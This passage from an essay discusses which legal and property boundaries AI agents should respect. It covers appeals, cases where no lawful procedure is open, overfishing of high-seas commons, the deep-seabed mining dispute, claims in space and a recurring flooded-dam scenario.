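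An AI agent needs to know when a boundary change takes effect, which body made it and whether an appeal could suspend it. It can usually find this in a land or company register, a court's list of cases, an official gazette or a treaty collection. A press release or a minister's speech isn't enough. Until the change takes effect, the agent should respect the old boundary, but it shouldn't help anyone defeat the change, for instance by emptying a company's accounts the night before it files for bankruptcy. Before doing anything it can't undo, such as demolishing a house, it should also wait until the time for appeal has passed.

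### Where no procedure is open

Some people have no lawful way to challenge a boundary. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside every petition against slavery without discussing it, and enslaved people could neither vote nor testify against white people in Southern courts. Asking them to respect slaveholders' property claims until the law changed would have meant asking them to remain enslaved.

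An AI has no reason to respect a boundary that encloses a person as property. The person's own body is the boundary that counts, and the "owner" is violating it. Land and borders are harder cases. A displaced family may have waited decades for a court to hear them. If an AI took the land back for them by force, it would be deciding for itself the date from which ownership is judged, and other claimants would want the same help. But an AI that simply defended the present holder would be helping to keep the courts closed to the family.

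An AI can tell a user plainly that the family has the better claim. It can collect deeds, photographs and testimony before witnesses die, help draft petitions and lawsuits abroad, and help organize a peaceful protest after explaining the legal risks. It can refuse to carry out an eviction when the occupants have had no hearing. It should also refuse to help close whatever procedures remain, for example by designing an electoral map that leaves the displaced with no representative.

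Some holders will wait all this out. Accepting that seems reasonable for a disputed field, where a wrong judgement by the AI could displace a new set of people. It seems much less reasonable as the harm grows, and nobody has shown how much harm is too much to accept.

### The dam

The company that owns the dam may have become insolvent without the city's agent knowing. If a court appointed an administrator this afternoon, the directors the agent has been phoning may no longer control the gates or be able to give valid permission. The administrator might answer within minutes, so the agent should search the insolvency register before phoning the directors again.

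The governments can also do more than consent on their own behalf, because many countries allow officials to requisition private property in an emergency and pay for it afterwards. If the agent reaches an official of the state that runs the valley, it should ask whether that state's law allows this and whether the official has the power to order it. A valid order would let the city act without the company's agreement, at least under that state's law, and the company could dispute the compensation in court after the flood.

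## What boundary rules leave unprotected: the high seas, outer space and other commons

The rules discussed so far depend on somebody who can give or refuse permission. Nobody can do that for ice on the Moon or tuna a thousand miles from land. These are commons, resources that many can use and nobody has the right to exclude others from using.

Suppose a fish stock on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's control, can sustain a catch of 100 a year. Three companies from different countries each run a fleet with its own AI, and each fleet catches 40 a year, for a total of 120. The AIs keep their ships out of national waters, stay clear of each other's nets and never touch each other's computers. Together they overfish the stock without crossing anyone's boundary, because the fish belong to nobody until somebody catches them.

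A simple model shows what happens. Suppose the sea could support a stock of 1,000 and the fleets start when it is 500, the size at which it grows fastest. If S is the stock and t counts years, then

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + 0.4\,S_t\left(1 - \frac{S_t}{1000}\right) - 120$$

After five years the stock has fallen only to 395, so the fleets could easily miss the problem. After ten years it is 241, and in the fourteenth year the fleets catch the last fish. By then each has caught about 549. If each had taken a third of 100 every year, it would have caught only 467 after fourteen years. But it would have passed 549 in the seventeenth year and could have kept fishing.

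One fleet could save the stock alone by halving its catch to 20, but the other two would then each catch twice as much as it did. An AI that serves only its own company has little reason to cut its catch first.

Counting each fish's skin as a boundary, as Dalrymple would to some degree, doesn't help. That rule would forbid catching the first fish as strongly as the last, so it couldn't produce a limit of 100.

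### Ruin or rules

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the same argument about a shared pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so he and every other herdsman keep adding animals. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied commons that people had not ruined. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Outsiders who bought land in the village got no right to the pasture. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), also describes experiments in which participants shared a resource. When they could talk to each other, they overharvested less and earned more together, even though nobody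 could enforce their promises, which contradicted the predictions of game theory. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world gave her reason to doubt that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists what these institutions have in common. One principle is clear boundaries around the resource and around the group of people who may harvest it. Others are that the rules suit local conditions, that most of the people they affect can help change them, and that monitors check on the resource and its users.

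Hardin later narrowed his claim. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he predicts ruin for an "unmanaged commons" and blames the loss of ocean fish on people who treated the freedom of the seas as an unlimited right to fish. This fits most of Ostrom's findings. He and Ostrom differ more over how often users can manage a commons by themselves.

The three fleets are better placed than Törbel's villagers in some ways, because their AIs can talk constantly and track each other's ships by satellite. They might well agree to split a catch of 100 equally. But the high seas have no boundary around their users, so a fourth fleet could arrive the next year and take 40. The agreement might also count as an illegal cartel, since three competitors would be restricting supply. The AIs would do better to take their proposal to their governments.

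A boundary that keeps other users out isn't enough to protect the stock either. If the three fleets had exclusive rights to it and still took 40 each, it would collapse just as fast.

### What the law of the sea has instead of owners

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls the fish within 200 nautical miles of its shore and sets the catch limit. Beyond that, ships of every country may sail and fish, and no state may claim sovereignty.

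This freedom comes with duties. States must take conservation measures that apply to their own nationals, aiming to keep stocks at a level that can produce the largest sustainable catch. States that fish the same stock must negotiate with each other. But the United Nations' *Background Paper* (1993) points out that the Convention makes no particular state responsible for setting the catch on the high seas. Early in the negotiations, some proposed international management, possibly by the body that was to govern the seabed, but these proposals failed.

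So the three fleets' governments have to negotiate but don't have to reach an agreement. A 1995 agreement on fish that migrate or straddle the 200-mile line strengthened the duty to cooperate. It allows only states that accept a regional fisheries organization's rules to fish the stocks that organization manages. But the agreement binds only the states that joined it, and a shipowner can register a ship in a country that hasn't. An AI could close part of this gap by keeping to the regional limit wherever its ship is registered.

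Governments adopted another agreement, the High Seas Treaty, in 2023 after nearly two decades of negotiations, and it took effect on 17 January 2026. It lets its parties create protected areas on the high seas, requires them to assess the environmental impact of planned activities, and provides for sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources, such as organisms that might yield medicines. Germany, Canada and Australia were among the countries that brought it to 100 parties in September 2026, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* later reported 104 parties. It said they still have to settle matters including how to activate the funds and set up the secretariat at their first conference, in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027.

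The treaty won't set the three fleets' limit, because its parties must not undermine the existing fisheries organizations. A protected area could still keep the fleets out of part of their fishing ground.

### The dispute over the seabed

The Convention does name an owner for the minerals on the deep seabed. The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* describes them as the "common heritage of mankind" and gives all rights in them to humanity as a whole, with the International Seabed Authority acting on its behalf. Mining must benefit everybody, with particular attention to developing countries. No state or company may appropriate any part of the deep seabed, and nobody may recognize such a claim. A company can own minerals it has brought up, but only under the Authority's rules.

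The United States never ratified the Convention. A 1980 American law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up licensing. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon applied to mine metal-rich nodules between Hawaii and Mexico. In January 2026 it expanded the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), The Metals Company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga already hold contracts from the Authority to explore part of this area.

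*US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports NOAA's position that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. On this view, states may take nodules from the seabed much as they may take fish from the high seas. The International Seabed Authority and the European Commission reject the American legal position. Because the United States isn't a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, their case depends on customary law. They can point to the Convention's 172 parties and to a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration, supported by the United States, that called the seabed common heritage. The United States replies that it has treated mining as a freedom of the high seas since at least 1980.

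Conservation groups sued in September 2026 over NOAA's certification of one of the company's exploration applications. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the plaintiffs' own account, accuses the agency of withholding documents the public was entitled to review. NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the larger application, which covers both exploration and mining (PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026)). Certification isn't a permit, and an environmental review would follow. Forty-six countries want to slow the industry, and nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

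Suppose an AI agent buys nickel for a Japanese battery maker, and a seller offers nickel from seabed nodules mined under only an American permit. American law would treat the seller as the owner, but Japan, as a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, has a duty not to recognize the claim. The agent can't settle this with a rule to respect property, because the dispute is about whether the seller owns the nickel. It should tell the battery maker about the dispute before paying.

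### Claims in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, leaves space free for all states to explore and use. Article II bars states from appropriating any part of it, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Under Article IX, a state must consult others before doing anything it has reason to think would seriously interfere with their activities. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise it. A private company's AI-run rover would therefore be its government's responsibility, unlike the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

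The treaty does not expressly settle who owns ice or metal once somebody has dug it up. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, treat extraction as compatible with Article II. They also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others are expected to coordinate before they act. More than 50 countries have signed, but Russia and China have not. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which tried to make the Moon's resources common heritage, attracted few countries and none of the main space powers.

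Supporters of these laws compare extraction to fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. But that rule leaves fisheries open to overfishing, and a company could likewise remove all the ice from a crater near the Moon's south pole without ever claiming the crater. Unlike fish, the ice can't reproduce to replace what is taken.

Neyman wants his night-watchman AI to stop early claims to space. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, he imagines that in 1700 England gave the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks people today should regard such a treaty as illegitimate, because the powers of 1700 couldn't speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. If countries made a similar deal today, Neyman would have the watchman stop any country that sent out probes to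 settle its share. He hasn't worked out how or when parts of space should open to claims.

One reader replied that such a ban is unnecessary because these claims lapse anyway. Britain has almost no presence in space, so today's space powers would ignore its claim to the galaxy. The Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494 divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe between Spain and Portugal, but the two kept renegotiating it and other countries mostly ignored it.

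This is a fair point about paper claims, but other countries could ignore the Treaty of Tordesillas because they had ships too. A state whose AI-run probes reached the best asteroids decades before anyone else's wouldn't need others to accept its claim. The treaty also had lasting effects, and it helps explain why Brazilians speak Portuguese.

Unclaimed resources raise a harder problem than the gas field, where each state could fall back on drilling its own side. Suppose two states want an asteroid worth 100, but only the first can reach it soon, at a cost of 20. If the first to arrive may keep it, the fallbacks are 80 and 0, and Nash's formula gives the first state 90. If nobody may mine without an agreement, both fallbacks are 0 and each state gets 50. No existing boundary determines which rule applies, and the leading state will resist any rule that leaves it worse off than racing ahead.

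### What each repair would cost

Giving a commons an owner creates somebody who loses if it collapses. Governments did much the same when they extended their control over fish to 200 miles, though nobody could divide up the atmosphere this way. Landlocked countries got no zone of their own, and any first division tends to favour whoever is already there, an advantage Locke's proviso was meant to limit. Ownership also doesn't guarantee care. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, and by 1992 the cod off Newfoundland had collapsed, largely under Canadian management. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that an owner may even profit from wiping out a slow-growing species, if the money from selling it all now would grow faster in a bank than the population would in the sea.

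Another repair would put each person's share of a commons inside that person's boundary. Dalrymple's goals of clean water and food for everyone are close to this idea, though he keeps them separate from the boundary rules. Shares of this kind would protect people who never fish, and a coastal village that lived on the fish stock would have a complaint against the fleets. But eight billion people would hold shares, and if fishing needed the consent of every one of them, nobody could fish. If representatives consented for them, all the problems of speaking for a group would return, and people not yet born would have no say. A baseline of food and water would also not protect the fish stock if the village could buy other food.

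Developers could instead add a separate limit on use, so that an AI may not help take more than the stock can replace. This fits the fishery best, but it means that one principle about boundaries is not enough. Somebody has to estimate the limit and may get it wrong, as Canada's scientists did when they overestimated the cod. Somebody also has to divide it. Dividing by past catches rewards the fleets that took the most, while equal shares for every country would give some countries without ships a quota to sell. A limit also works only if most of the fleets follow it. If the limit is 100 and one AI cuts its catch to a third of that while the other two keep taking 40 each, the total is still about 113 and the stock still collapses.

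I think a catch limit is hard to avoid whichever solution people choose, because an owner also has to decide how much to catch, and individual shares have to add up to some total. It would be better if a fisheries organization set the limit rather than an AI developer, since governments can contest the organization's figures. Where no organization covers a fish stock, an AI could at least report its catches accurately, tell its company when the fleets together are taking too much, and press for negotiations.

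### The dam

The danger at the dam may have come from a commons. Suppose the dam can safely pass 100 units of water an hour, and the worst storms used to bring 70. Four towns upstream then built flood walls, each on its own land. Because the river can no longer spread over their meadows, each wall sends another 10 units downstream, and the worst storms now bring 110. One wall alone would have been harmless, and the towns respected every property line.

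The city would struggle to hold any one town responsible under the *Trail Smelter* test. The agent can't undo the walls tonight, but it can save its river readings, which the governments along the river would need in order to agree on how much floodwater each town may send downstream.
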